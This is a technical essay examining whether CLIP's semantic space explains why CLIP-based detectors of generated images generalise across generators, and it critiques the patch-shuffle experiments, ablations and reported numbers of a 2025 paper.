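# Does CLIP's semantic space explain its cross-domain generalisation? How to test the claim

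## CLIP, shortcuts and the detection of generated images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the picture and caption match. Researchers have since reused the image encoder for many other tasks, including telling photographs from generated images. Detectors built on CLIP often keep working on images from generators absent from their training data, where other networks tend to fail. In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) attribute this to CLIP's well-organised semantic space, which they think keeps a detector's decisions aligned with meanings that are stable across domains.

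### Training and the feature space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both encoders from scratch on the pairs. Training runs in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. For each batch the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption, $N \times N$ values in all, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, that is, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The contrastive loss is then

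$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm is the log-probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from the batch, and the second is the log-probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Minimising the loss raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. The temperature $\tau$, a learned parameter, sets how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities.

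A detector uses only CLIP's image encoder and takes the encoder's output as its feature vector. In ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP that reads an image as a grid of patches 14 pixels wide, this vector has 768 entries. Images with similar content end up close together because their captions are similar. For example, the captions of two photographs of different churches share much of their vocabulary, so the text encoder gives them similar vectors, and the loss pulls both images towards the same region. Chu and colleagues describe the result as a space in which similar images cluster and different categories stay clearly apart. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, by embedding the category names as text and picking the name closest to the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the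 ImageNet photo collection, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's training loss rewards any information that helps match an image to its caption and does not explicitly penalise the rest. It therefore does not determine how much of the image vector describes content and how much describes texture, compression or other traces. This is important for detection because the same caption may fit both a generated church and a photographed one.

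### Putting a classifier on a backbone

A backbone is a pretrained image encoder used to build a classifier for a particular task. The simplest such classifier uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which needs no further training. It stores the feature vectors of labelled images, finds the stored vector closest to that of a new image, and gives the new image the same label.

A linear probe is a single layer trained on the features of a frozen backbone. It computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $w$ holds one weight per entry of that vector, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the probe divides the feature space with one flat boundary.

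Full fine-tuning updates the backbone's weights as well. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more restricted alternative for language models that trains fewer weights. For a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$, the method leaves $W_0$ unchanged, adds a product $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ is small. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which has about a million weights, a rank-8 update has 16,384. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered backbone, but the trained model need not stay close to it. Hu and colleagues note that raising the rank to that of the original matrices roughly recovers the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

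A nearest-neighbour rule or a linear probe leaves CLIP's image embeddings unchanged, so any generalisation it shows depends on distinctions CLIP learned in pretraining. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the embeddings to fit the new training data, which may destroy the structure that made CLIP attractive.

### Domains and shortcuts

A domain is a source or style of images with its own statistics, such as sketches, or the output of one image generator. Cross-domain generalisation is a classifier's accuracy on domains absent from its training data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) treats each camera location as a domain, using photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at 20 fixed spots in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of these locations misclassified 19.06% of test images from the same ten and 41.04% of those from new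 locations, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other domains. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Testing the network on more pictures from the same source cannot expose the fault, because the cows in those pictures stand on grass too. A larger training dataset does not necessarily fix it either, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets retain systematic biases.

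Detectors of generated images can fail on images from a generator they weren't trained on. In *GenImage*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its accuracy was 99.9% on new images from that generator but 54.9% on images from Midjourney, where guessing would give 50%. It still scored 98.2% on Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model, so detectors evidently transfer well between some generators. They may not transfer equally well in both directions. A network trained on images from ADM, a diffusion model, scored 97.1% on images from GLIDE, another diffusion model, while one trained on GLIDE images scored 56.0% on ADM images.

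### Churches and bedrooms

Generator artifacts and semantic artifacts can both mislead a detector. A generator artifact is a trace that the generation process leaves in an image, whatever the image shows. For instance, many generators build a large image by enlarging a smaller internal one, which can leave a faint periodic pattern in the image's frequency spectrum. A semantic artifact is a link between image content and the real/generated label that holds only in a particular dataset. If all the photographs in a training set were landscapes and all the generated images portraits, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising faces.

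Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Semantic Artifacts for Generalized AI-generated Image Detection*, tested whether image content affects detection when the generator stays the same. They took photographs of churches from a public collection, generated church images with SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model, using the prompt "A photo of a church", and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two apart. The detector made no mistakes on new church images. But it classified every generated bedroom image as real, even though the bedroom images came from the same photo collection and generator. A detector trained on bedrooms failed on churches in the same way.

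A new generator cannot have caused the failure, because the test did not include one. The detector had not simply learnt that churches are fake, because both the real and the generated images showed churches. It more likely relied on differences between generated and photographed churches, or on a trace that it could detect only in images with familiar content. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to semantic artifacts, though they use the term somewhat loosely. They found characteristic patterns in the spectra of real photographs too, and they acknowledge that these may come from a dataset's preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing, as well as from what the pictures show.

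### Accuracy, average precision and AUC

The church detector could still distinguish generated bedrooms from real ones to some extent, but not every metric shows this. A detector gives each image a score for being generated. Accuracy is the share of images whose scores fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. Average precision and AUC use no threshold and measure only how well the scores rank generated images above real ones. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each generated image, the share of generated images among those ranked at or above it, and then averaging these shares.

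On bedrooms, the church detector had an accuracy of 50% and an average precision of 98.2%. The generated bedrooms mostly scored above the real ones, but they all stayed under the threshold of 0.5. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.0001, accuracy rose to 95.3%. This adjustment is of little use in practice, because finding the right value requires labelled images from the new domain. For the bedroom detector on churches, the best threshold they tried was ten times lower still.

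### The frozen-CLIP detector of 2023

The observation that needs explaining goes back to *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023). The paper starts with an established detector, a ResNet-50 trained end to end on images from ProGAN, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs are an older type of generator that diffusion models have largely replaced. The detector caught about 60% of the fakes from two other GANs but only 3% of those from a latent diffusion model, and it classified over 99% of the real photographs correctly. Ojha and colleagues concluded that it had learnt to look for traces left by GANs and treated every image without them as real.

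They therefore passed the same ProGAN data (360,000 generated images and as many photographs, in 20 categories) through a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and classified the resulting features with either a nearest-neighbour rule or a linear layer. They chose CLIP for two reasons unrelated to the orderliness of its semantic space: it had been trained on a very large number of images, and its small patches might preserve low-level detail.

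The tests used 19 sets of images. On the generators furthest from ProGAN, which were diffusion models and an open version of DALL-E, the nearest-neighbour rule averaged 82–84% accuracy and the linear layer about 82%, compared with 53–58% for networks trained end to end. The linear layer's average precision on these generators was 95.0%, compared with 75.5% for the best end-to-end network. A badly placed threshold explains only part of the difference. When Ojha and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 the best possible threshold for each test set, its average accuracy over all 19 rose to 76.3%, still below the linear layer's 81.4% and the best nearest-neighbour variant's 84.3%. The result also held in the opposite direction, where a linear layer trained on images from a latent diffusion model reached an average precision of 97.3% on GANs, compared with 60.2% for the end-to-end network.

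When Ojha and colleagues trained the CLIP encoder itself on the ProGAN images, its average accuracy over the 19 sets was 60.6%, slightly below that of the ResNet-50 trained the same way, so CLIP's weights alone do not explain the frozen detector's performance. The frozen detector's accuracy also varied between sets, and with a linear layer it was only 57.5% on images from SAN, a network that enlarges low-resolution pictures.

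Detectors with later backbones do better. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5% with DINOv3-H+, an encoder trained without captions. The 2023 detector gets 75.4% on the same benchmark, though the two detectors also differ in training data and method.

### The standard test sets

Zhu and colleagues built GenImage from 1,331,167 ImageNet photographs and 1,350,000 generated images of the same 1,000 categories. Seven of its eight generators are diffusion models (ADM, GLIDE, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, VQDM and Wukong), and the other, BigGAN, is a GAN. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to train a detector on one generator's subset and test it on the others. Zhu and colleagues train on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset and average the results over all eight subsets, including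 the one used for training.

That average overstates how well a detector generalises. The ResNet-50 of Zhu and colleagues averages 72.1% because its scores on the two versions of Stable Diffusion and on Wukong are near-perfect. Its mean over the other five generators is 55.8%. Chu and colleagues count the same three subsets as in-domain when they analyse CLIP layer by layer. Differences in compression and file format between real and generated images can inflate scores further, a bias that Li and colleagues list among the known faults of common benchmarks.

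AIGCDetectBenchmark covers a wider range of generators. The version that Chu and colleagues use has 16 subsets: the eight generators of GenImage, seven more GAN subsets (ProGAN, StyleGAN, StyleGAN2, CycleGAN, StarGAN, GauGAN and the face collection WhichFaceIsReal) and DALL·E 2. Li and colleagues report 17, with SDXL added, so averages from different papers do not always cover the same images.

An average can also hide opposite changes in accuracy on individual generators. *Look Closer* (2026) trained Xception, a convolutional network, on patches of different sizes. Increasing the patch size from 32 to 64 pixels raised mean accuracy on GenImage from 94.3% to 95.2%, but accuracy on Midjourney fell from 93.4% to 84.3% while accuracy on VQDM rose from 87.7% to 99.4%.

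*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes several newer test sets that collect images as they circulate online. Chameleon holds about 26,000 real and generated images from the web. The generated ones come from unknown generators and were realistic enough to pass a test with human viewers. WildRF takes images from Reddit, Facebook and X, including any that were compressed or edited before collection. The frozen-CLIP detector of 2023 does much worse on these sets. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it scores 55.3% on WildRF and 50.7% on Chameleon, compared with 72.5% on AIGCDetectBenchmark and 64.1% on GenImage.

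## The claim and the patch-shuffle experiment behind it

Chu and colleagues expected CLIP's semantic space to protect a detector against semantic artifacts, but after ordinary fine-tuning their detector did well on generators seen in training and poorly on unseen ones. When they cut the training images into squares and shuffled them before fine-tuning, accuracy on unseen generators rose sharply. They offer the semantic-regulariser claim to explain this rise.

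### The wording of the claim

In their introduction, Chu and colleagues call CLIP's semantic space "a natural regulator of cross-domain generalization". They argue that it keeps the decision boundary aligned with semantics that are stable across domains, so that the detector relies mainly on generator artifacts. They locate this effect in CLIP's deeper layers and say it works "once semantic bias is suppressed". This condition makes the claim harder to refute, because under it a CLIP detector that overfits without shuffling is not a counterexample.

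The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, which has placed churches in one region of the feature space and bedrooms in another. Ordinary fine-tuning lets a detector separate real from generated images by whatever scene-level differences the training set contains. Shuffling destroys most of those differences, but the deep layers still group churches with churches and bedrooms with bedrooms. The detector therefore has to tell real from generated images within each group, using the local traces of generation that remain. On this account, these traces carry over to other generators better than scene-level differences do.

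Shuffling could help CLIP even if the rest of the claim is false. For the claim to be true, the deep semantic structure must be a cause of the generalisation, so the most informative experiments alter this structure and keep the shuffling the same. The claim also concerns fine-tuned detectors, whereas the frozen-CLIP detector of 2023 generalised without shuffling or any change to the encoder.

### Patch shuffle

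Patch shuffle cuts an image into square patches and puts them back in random order, leaving the pixels inside each patch unchanged. Chu and colleagues crop every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch size of $P$ pixels gives $(224/P)^2$ patches: 784 for $P$ = 8, 256 for $P$ = 14, 196 for $P$ = 16 and 49 for $P$ = 32. Shuffling breaks up objects larger than a patch, preserves fine texture, and creates artificial edges where unrelated patches meet.

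Zheng and colleagues proposed patch shuffling in 2024 to help detectors that fail on unfamiliar scenes, and they trained a patch-based classifier end to end on the shuffled images. Chu and colleagues later applied the technique to CLIP and asked why it helps CLIP as much as it does.

Its effect on a vision transformer depends on how the shuffled patches line up with the encoder's own grid. The encoder turns each of its patches $x_i$ into a vector $Ex_i$ and adds a vector $p_i$ that encodes the patch's position. If the shuffle uses the same grid, the network receives

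$$z_i = E x_{\pi(i)} + p_i$$

where $\pi$ is the random order. Every patch then arrives intact and only its position is wrong. For ViT-B/32, a CLIP encoder that reads patches 32 pixels wide, this happens at $P$ = 32. At $P$ = 14, each of the encoder's patches contains pieces of at least nine shuffled ones, with artificial edges between them. The two settings therefore disturb the encoder in different ways, although both destroy the layout of the scene.

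Cropping removes part of the scene even before the shuffle. A 224-by-224-pixel crop covers about 19% of a 512-by-512 Stable Diffusion image and about 5% of a 1,024-by-1,024 Midjourney image.

### CLIP against four other detectors

Chu and colleagues tested whether shuffling helps detectors in general by training five of them on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset of GenImage, using several patch sizes. The five were two convolutional networks (CNNSpot and Xception), two detectors they class as transformers (AIDE and FatFormer), and CLIP's image encoder tuned with LoRA. Shuffling substantially improved only the CLIP detector; the other four lost accuracy or failed to converge on shuffled images.

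They conclude that the gain is largely unique to CLIP and comes from its vision-language pretraining, where it already learned semantic relationships. They argue that networks trained from scratch learn semantics and low-level statistics together in one feature space and depend on global layout for both, so shuffling leaves them with little to learn from.

But two of the four comparison detectors contain CLIP. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes AIDE as combining low-level statistics from selected patches with features from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. *Forgery-aware Adaptive Transformer for Generalizable Synthetic Image Detection* (2023) builds FatFormer on CLIP's pretrained image and text encoders. Chu and colleagues themselves call AIDE CLIP-based in their survey of earlier work. So three of the five detectors used vision-language pretraining,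 and one of those three gained from shuffling.

Architecture could explain the results at least as well as pretraining does. CNNSpot and Xception are convolutional, and their filters slide across the artificial edges that shuffling creates. AIDE's version of CLIP is a ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional. AIDE's other branch ranks patches 32 pixels wide by their frequency content, which artificial edges would distort. FatFormer inserts adapters between the stages of CLIP's transformer, and these contain convolutions and a wavelet transform chosen because it retains spatial structure. The LoRA-tuned encoder has none of these components. A plain vision transformer treats its patches as an unordered set, apart from their position vectors, so it should be unusually tolerant of shuffling whatever its pretraining.

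Two earlier results also suggest that a network without CLIP can do well with little scene layout. Zheng and colleagues trained a patch-based classifier on shuffled images and describe it as effective, and the Xception in *Look Closer* did well on GenImage after training on small patches. That Xception saw patches without artificial edges between them, so such edges may explain why the Xception in the five-way comparison did poorly. Architecture can also matter a good deal within the CLIP family. Replacing AIDE's CLIP ConvNeXt with a CLIP vision transformer reduced accuracy on AIGCDetectBenchmark from 92.77% to 80.87%.

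The comparison lacks a vision transformer pretrained on images alone and tuned with LoRA on the same shuffled data. If language supervision causes the gain, such a network should gain much less than CLIP. The experiment is feasible, since *PatchHead* (2026) and *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* both apply LoRA to DINOv3 in their detectors. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling the inputs of a frozen DINOv3 lowers its accuracy by 5.6 points on average, but did not tune the network on shuffled images. Until someone does, the evidence that the gain is "unique to CLIP" comes only from comparing five detectors that differ in much more than their pretraining.

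### Tuning shallow, middle and deep blocks

A vision transformer processes an image through a stack of blocks, 12 in ViT-B/32. Early blocks mostly represent local appearance, and later ones represent more of the image's content. Chu and colleagues tuned only the shallow, only the middle or only the deep blocks and froze the rest of the backbone, with and without shuffling. They again trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested on all eight GenImage subsets, five of which count as out-of-domain.

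Without shuffling, tuning shallow, middle or deep blocks gave similar results. In-domain accuracy quickly approached 100%, while out-of-domain accuracy fluctuated around 65%. With shuffling, out-of-domain accuracy rose from about 67% to 75% when shallow or middle blocks were tuned, and from 68% to 84% when deep blocks were tuned.

They take the larger gain to mean that deep blocks hold CLIP's semantic structure, which normally dominates the decision and picks up semantic artifacts from the training data. On this account, shuffling helps most in those blocks because it weakens that dominance. This is a reasonable explanation of where the shortcut was, but it does not establish that the semantic structure protects the detector.

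The runs without shuffling test more directly whether the deep blocks' pretrained weights protect against overfitting. Tuning only the shallow or middle blocks leaves those weights unchanged. If they did protect against overfitting, these runs should have generalised better than the run that altered the deep blocks, but their out-of-domain accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 68% for that run. With shuffling, the run that altered the deep blocks did better by about nine points.

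Chu and colleagues nevertheless freeze the deep blocks in their final detector. They reason that these blocks are the main source of domain bias and also contain the geometry that stabilises representations across domains, so training should not change them. The layer-wise results support the claim about domain bias, and they offer a separate ablation for the claim about geometry.

### Freezing the deep blocks

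The final method, SemAnti (short for semantic-antagonistic fine-tuning), tunes the early and middle blocks on shuffled images and freezes the rest. To test this choice of blocks, Chu and colleagues froze different groups and measured mean performance over the eight GenImage subsets. All four runs below used shuffling. The block ranges are given as in the paper, including the overlap at block 8.

| Frozen blocks | Accuracy | Average precision |
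|---|---|---|
| None | 89.66% | 96.05% |
| 8–12 | 90.12% | 96.73% |
| 5–8 and 8–12 | 82.17% | 90.16% |
| All | 60.79% | 65.16% |

Freezing the last group adds 0.46 points of accuracy and 0.68 points of average precision over freezing nothing. This comparison is the paper's closest to a controlled test of the claim, because the shuffling stays the same and only the treatment of the deep blocks changes. The model performs nearly as well without the protection that is supposed to be indispensable.

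The 0.46-point effect of freezing is also doubtful, because Chu and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. With about 12,000 test images per generator, chance in the choice of images would move an eight-subset mean near 90% by only about 0.1 points. But training runs with identical settings can also produce different scores, and without repeats we can't tell how much they vary. As a rough indication, SemAnti with ViT-B/32 scores 91.32% on GenImage in the main comparison and 90.12% in the ablation, where the settings appear to be the same. That 1.2-point difference is more than twice the effect of freezing.

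The other rows do not support preservation either. Freezing the middle blocks as well lowers performance by almost eight points. Freezing everything except a linear classifier leaves CLIP's semantic space unchanged and gives the worst result. That result is compatible with the view of Chu and his co-authors, who accept that the semantic layers cannot detect transferable artifacts by themselves. They also write that freezing the early blocks is what severely hurts performance, but none of the four runs freezes only those blocks.

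The encoder's output is $\phi(x) = f_{\text{deep}}(f_{\text{early}}(x))$, so if training changes $f_{\text{early}}$, the features change even when $f_{\text{deep}}$ is frozen. Chu and colleagues' method freezes the weights of certain layers. They describe this as freezing the semantic subspace, but the directions that carry image content in the final features can still change.

Shuffling has a much larger effect than freezing. In the same ablation, it raises mean accuracy by 8.40 points, from 81.72% to 90.12%. The paper does not state whether the last blocks were frozen in the run without shuffling. If they were, freezing the semantic layers did not prevent overfitting. If they were not, the gain includes the effect of freezing, and shuffling alone accounts for 7.94 points.

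Average precision rises by only 1.98 points, from 94.75% to 96.73%. The detector trained without shuffling must have averaged at least 91.6% on the five out-of-domain subsets, because its overall mean would require that even if it ranked the three in-domain subsets perfectly. It was therefore already ranking most unfamiliar generated images above the real ones. Much of the improvement came from moving the scores relative to the threshold, which corrected the same fault that made the church detector call every bedroom real. A theory of why shuffling works has to explain that shift as well as the better separation of the two classes.

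### The t-SNE plots

For the remaining evidence, Chu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features of real and generated images under different settings. t-SNE draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, keeping near neighbours together where possible.

In the original CLIP, images cluster by content, and shuffling their patches largely breaks up the clusters. When SemAnti is trained without shuffling, the plot of Stable Diffusion 1.4 test images splits cleanly into real and generated, with almost 100% accuracy, but images with similar content no longer lie together. On ADM images, the same detector mixes up cats, dogs and buses, does not reliably separate real from generated images, and scores 65%. When SemAnti is trained with shuffling, images still cluster by content in both plots, with real images towards the centre and generated ones towards the edge. Accuracy is 97% on Stable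 Diffusion 1.4 and 87.4% on ADM. The plots for six further generators follow a similar pattern. On BigGAN, for example, accuracy is 50.2% without shuffling and 78.1% with it. Shuffling also adds about 14 points on GLIDE and 13 on VQDM, but slightly lowers accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong.

This is the most direct evidence for the claim, since orderly content clusters and good generalisation appear together, and both are missing when the detector trains on unshuffled images. If SemAnti without shuffling kept its deep blocks frozen, as its name implies, the plots also show that shuffling preserved the semantic structure and freezing those blocks did not.

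That still leaves the direction of causation open. If a detector can reach almost 100% accuracy on its training data by exploiting scene layout, training will change the features to fit that layout. Without that cue, training should disturb the pretrained features less. Intact clusters could then be a by-product of removing the shortcut and contribute nothing to accuracy. One can even read visible content clusters as a defect, a sign that the features still encode content when they ought to describe only how an image was made.

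The plots are also weak evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve cluster sizes, distances between clusters or directions in the original space. Chu and colleagues describe an axis of authenticity that runs alongside the semantic one, but a direction in a t-SNE plot need not correspond to any direction in the features. They could have tested for a common axis by comparing mean features. If $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the mean features of generated and real images with content $c$, the differences $\mu_{c,1} - \mu_{c,0}$ should point roughly the same way for churches, bedrooms and all other content, including on new generators. They report no such measurement, and no figure for how well the clusters match the content of the images. They also say that shuffling reduces "semantic entropy", but they neither define nor measure it.

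### Conflicting numbers

Chu and colleagues posted the paper on 24 November 2025, and its submission history lists only that version. Several results in the main text do not match those in the appendix. The largest differences concern ViT-L/14 and the size of the shuffled patches.

| Patch size | GenImage, main text | GenImage, appendix | AIGCDetectBenchmark, main text | AIGCDetectBenchmark, appendix |
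|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.92% | 71.85% | 78.73% | 91.43% |
| 14 | 82.58% | 86.08% | 89.93% | 90.18% |
| 16 | 85.88% | 73.28% | 94.90% | 94.90% |
| 32 | 79.45% | 80.19% | 80.88% | 80.88% |

At size 16, which the main text recommends for this encoder, accuracy on GenImage is 85.88% in the main text and 73.28% in the appendix. The lower figure is almost the same as the 73.29% listed for the 2023 frozen-CLIP detector, which uses the same encoder without shuffling. Size 16 gives the best average over the two benchmarks if we use the main-text figures, but size 14 does if we use the appendix figures. Different settings might account for some of this discrepancy, but they would have to leave other cells identical to the second decimal.

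For ViT-B/32 with a patch size of 14, accuracy on GenImage is 89.66% in the main text's patch-size comparison but 91.32% in the appendix. The lower value matches the ablation run without freezing, so the two tables may describe different detectors. The accuracies quoted with the t-SNE plots also differ from the main results. ADM is 87.4% with the plots and 83.41% in the main results, while BigGAN is 78.1% with the plots and 88.03% in the main results.

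The explanation of patch size is also inconsistent. In the main text, Chu and colleagues write that small patches fail to remove semantic correlations and large ones destroy fine artifacts. In the appendix they write the reverse, that large patches leave the layout intact and small ones break up the artifacts. The second version makes geometrical sense, but neither fits the results well. Chu and colleagues recommend sizes of 14 to 16, but 16 is the worst of the four sizes for ViT-B/32, and for ViT-B/16 the best average over both benchmarks comes at size 8. If shuffling worked by balancing semantics against artifacts, one would expect accuracy to rise and fall more smoothly with patch size.

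Some of the scores for competing detectors are also wrong. On AIGCDetectBenchmark, CNNSpot and FreDect are each given the same scores for accuracy as for average precision, with means of 80.41% and 67.96% respectively. These are the average-precision values. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* gives accuracies of 70.78% and 64.03%. The error raises the competitors' scores, so it does not inflate SemAnti's lead.

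Another error probably inflates SemAnti's advantage in average precision over plain frozen CLIP. Chu and colleagues list the frozen-CLIP detector with a mean average precision of 73.53%. On GauGAN, they give it an average precision of 72.15% and an accuracy of 99.47%, which cannot both be right. If a test set has equal numbers of real and generated images and accuracy is 99.47%, average precision must be above 95%, even if every mistake is a real image ranked at the very top. The same row appears in the AIDE paper, where labels seem to have moved between neighbouring rows. The row that best matches the frozen detector's pattern of accuracies has a mean average precision of 91.12%. If that row is correct, SemAnti's advantage shrinks from about 25 points to about 8.

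SemAnti beats AIDE on both AIGCDetectBenchmark and GenImage only by using a different encoder for each. With ViT-L/14, trained on ProGAN, it reaches 94.90% accuracy on AIGCDetectBenchmark, compared with 92.77% for AIDE. With ViT-B/32, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reaches 91.32% on GenImage, compared with 86.88% for AIDE. ViT-L/14 never exceeds 86.08% on GenImage at any patch size, and ViT-B/32 never exceeds 83.99% on AIGCDetectBenchmark. Preprocessing may also contribute to the lead. In a test with Swin-T, a transformer unrelated to CLIP, Chu and colleagues found that cropping images without resizing them matched or improved accuracy on every GenImage subset, substantially on four of them. Many of the competing scores on GenImage are identical to those in the AIDE paper, so those detectors evidently did not use the new cropping.

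These faults weaken some findings more than others. The 16-point gain from tuning deep blocks with shuffling is much larger than the discrepancies in ViT-B/32's overall results, though not larger than those for every generator. A benefit also appears in both the ablation and the accuracies quoted with the plots, so it is reasonable to believe that shuffling helps this encoder on GenImage. The preferred patch size and the benefit of freezing deep blocks rest on differences no larger than the contradictions between the tables, and the semantic-regulariser claim depends heavily on the benefit of freezing.

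### Shuffling as an ordinary augmentation

Chu and colleagues give a coherent explanation of why a disruption as crude as shuffling could improve CLIP. Deep blocks gain most, as expected if that is where semantic artifacts cause harm. A network that has already learned what textures and objects look like may also handle shuffled images better than one that has to learn everything from them, so some kind of pretraining could well matter.

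The simpler reading is that shuffling is a data augmentation that removes a shortcut. The photographs and the Stable Diffusion images in the training set differ in composition as well as texture. A detector trained on whole images can use either cue, but the composition cue does not carry over to ADM or BigGAN. Shuffling makes composition useless during training, so the detector has to rely on texture. It loses a little accuracy on familiar generators and gains a lot on unfamiliar ones. The deep blocks would benefit most on this reading too, because they combine information from the whole image and so encode the most about composition.

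Chu and his co-authors write that conventional augmentation arguments cannot fully explain the improvement, and they cite the t-SNE plots in support. But the simpler reading is compatible with intact clusters and does not need them, or language in the pretraining, to explain the improvement. Their experiments vary the shuffling many times but hardly vary the semantic space. When they hold the shuffling fixed and protect the deep layers, the difference is 0.46 points in a single run. The experiments therefore do not establish whether the semantic space adds to the effect of shuffling or simply survives once the shortcut is gone.

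## Rival explanations and what each one predicts

The shuffling results of Chu and colleagues fit several explanations of why CLIP generalises. Other experiments change the test data, the encoder, the image content, the semantic directions or the pretraining. Each experiment can help distinguish between the explanations only if they predict different results for it.

### Three statements in one claim

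The semantic-regulariser claim combines three statements that can fail separately:

1. Shared representation: CLIP represents content in the same way across domains, so a generated church lies near photographed churches whichever generator made it.
2. Constraint: this arrangement limits the boundary a classifier learns, so a detector built on CLIP depends less on content than it would with other features.
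3. Cause: that limit is the reason the detector works on new domains.

Each statement needs its own kind of evidence. To check for a shared representation, one can train a classifier to recognise churches and bedrooms from the features of photographs, then test it on generated images. To check the constraint, one can measure how much a detector's score changes when an image's content is different but its origin is the same. The causal statement needs an experiment that alters the constraint while holding the encoder, the training data and the number of trained weights fixed.

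A representation shared across domains doesn't necessarily constrain a detector to ignore content. CLIP could separate churches from bedrooms in every domain, and a detector could use that separation to classify all images of churches as generated. Even a detector constrained to ignore content could fail to generalise to Midjourney images because it had learnt a pattern that only Stable Diffusion leaves.

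Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, argue nearly the opposite, that the semantic structure inherited from CLIP harms detectors. They acknowledge that finding this structure in a detector's features does not by itself prove harm, because it might coexist with the evidence of forgery without interfering. It might also be present without helping. Content clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore support the statement about shared representation but do not settle the other two.

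### Semantics as the answer and as a frame

"Relying on stable semantics" means different things in object recognition and in detection. In object recognition, the label is itself semantic. If CLIP places a sketch of a dog near photographs of dogs, a classifier trained on the photographs will probably label the sketch correctly, so the shared representation explains most of the generalisation. Consistent with this, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) found that CLIP models generalise to new combinations of class and style when they share internal features across styles.

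When detecting generated images, the label "real" or "generated" should be independent of content. Recognising a church in an image does not help a detector determine whether the image was photographed or generated. Semantics can therefore, at most, provide context for interpreting other evidence.

A made-up example shows how a frame could help. Suppose a detector measures the amount of fine detail in an image, and generated images always score two points lower than photographs of the same thing. Photographed brick walls score 10 and generated ones 8, while photographed skies score 4 and generated ones 2. Because a photographed sky has less detail than a generated wall, the best single threshold gets only three of the four groups right. A detector that also uses the content can set the threshold at 9 for walls and 3 for skies and get all four right, even though content alone does not predict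 whether an image is generated.

A linear probe can make this correction. If $d$ is the amount of detail and $k$ is 1 for walls and 0 for skies, the rule "generated if $3 + 6k - d > 0$" classifies every group correctly. This is probably the most favourable reading of the claim, and it fits Chu and colleagues' description of semantics as a scaffold. It requires the encoder to keep the detail as well as the content, and the correction to carry over to content that wasn't in the detector's training data. For example, a detector trained on walls and skies would need a suitable threshold for forests, which an orderly feature space might or might not provide.

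CLIP's success in object recognition is therefore poor evidence for the claim about detection. Its ability to recognise sketched dogs shows that its semantics can supply an answer across domains, but a detector needs those semantics to help interpret something else.

### A shortcut and a trace

Suppose now that content does predict the label in the training set. A detector uses two features, each pointing to "generated" or "real". One is content, such as whether the image is a portrait or a landscape, which predicts the label correctly for 90% of training images and 50% of test images. The other is a trace of the image's origin, which predicts it correctly for 80% of both. Real and generated images are equally common, and the two features' errors are independent within each class.

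Write $c$ for content and $t$ for the trace, with +1 for generated and −1 for real. The best possible classifier for the training images adds the evidence from both features:

$$s = c\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + t\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 2.20\,c + 1.39\,t$$

It classifies an image as generated when $s$ is above zero. When the two features disagree, the sign of $s$ matches the content feature because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, so the trace never changes a decision.

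| Features used | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 90% | 50% |
| Trace | 80% | 80% |
| Both, with the best weights for training | 90% | 50% |

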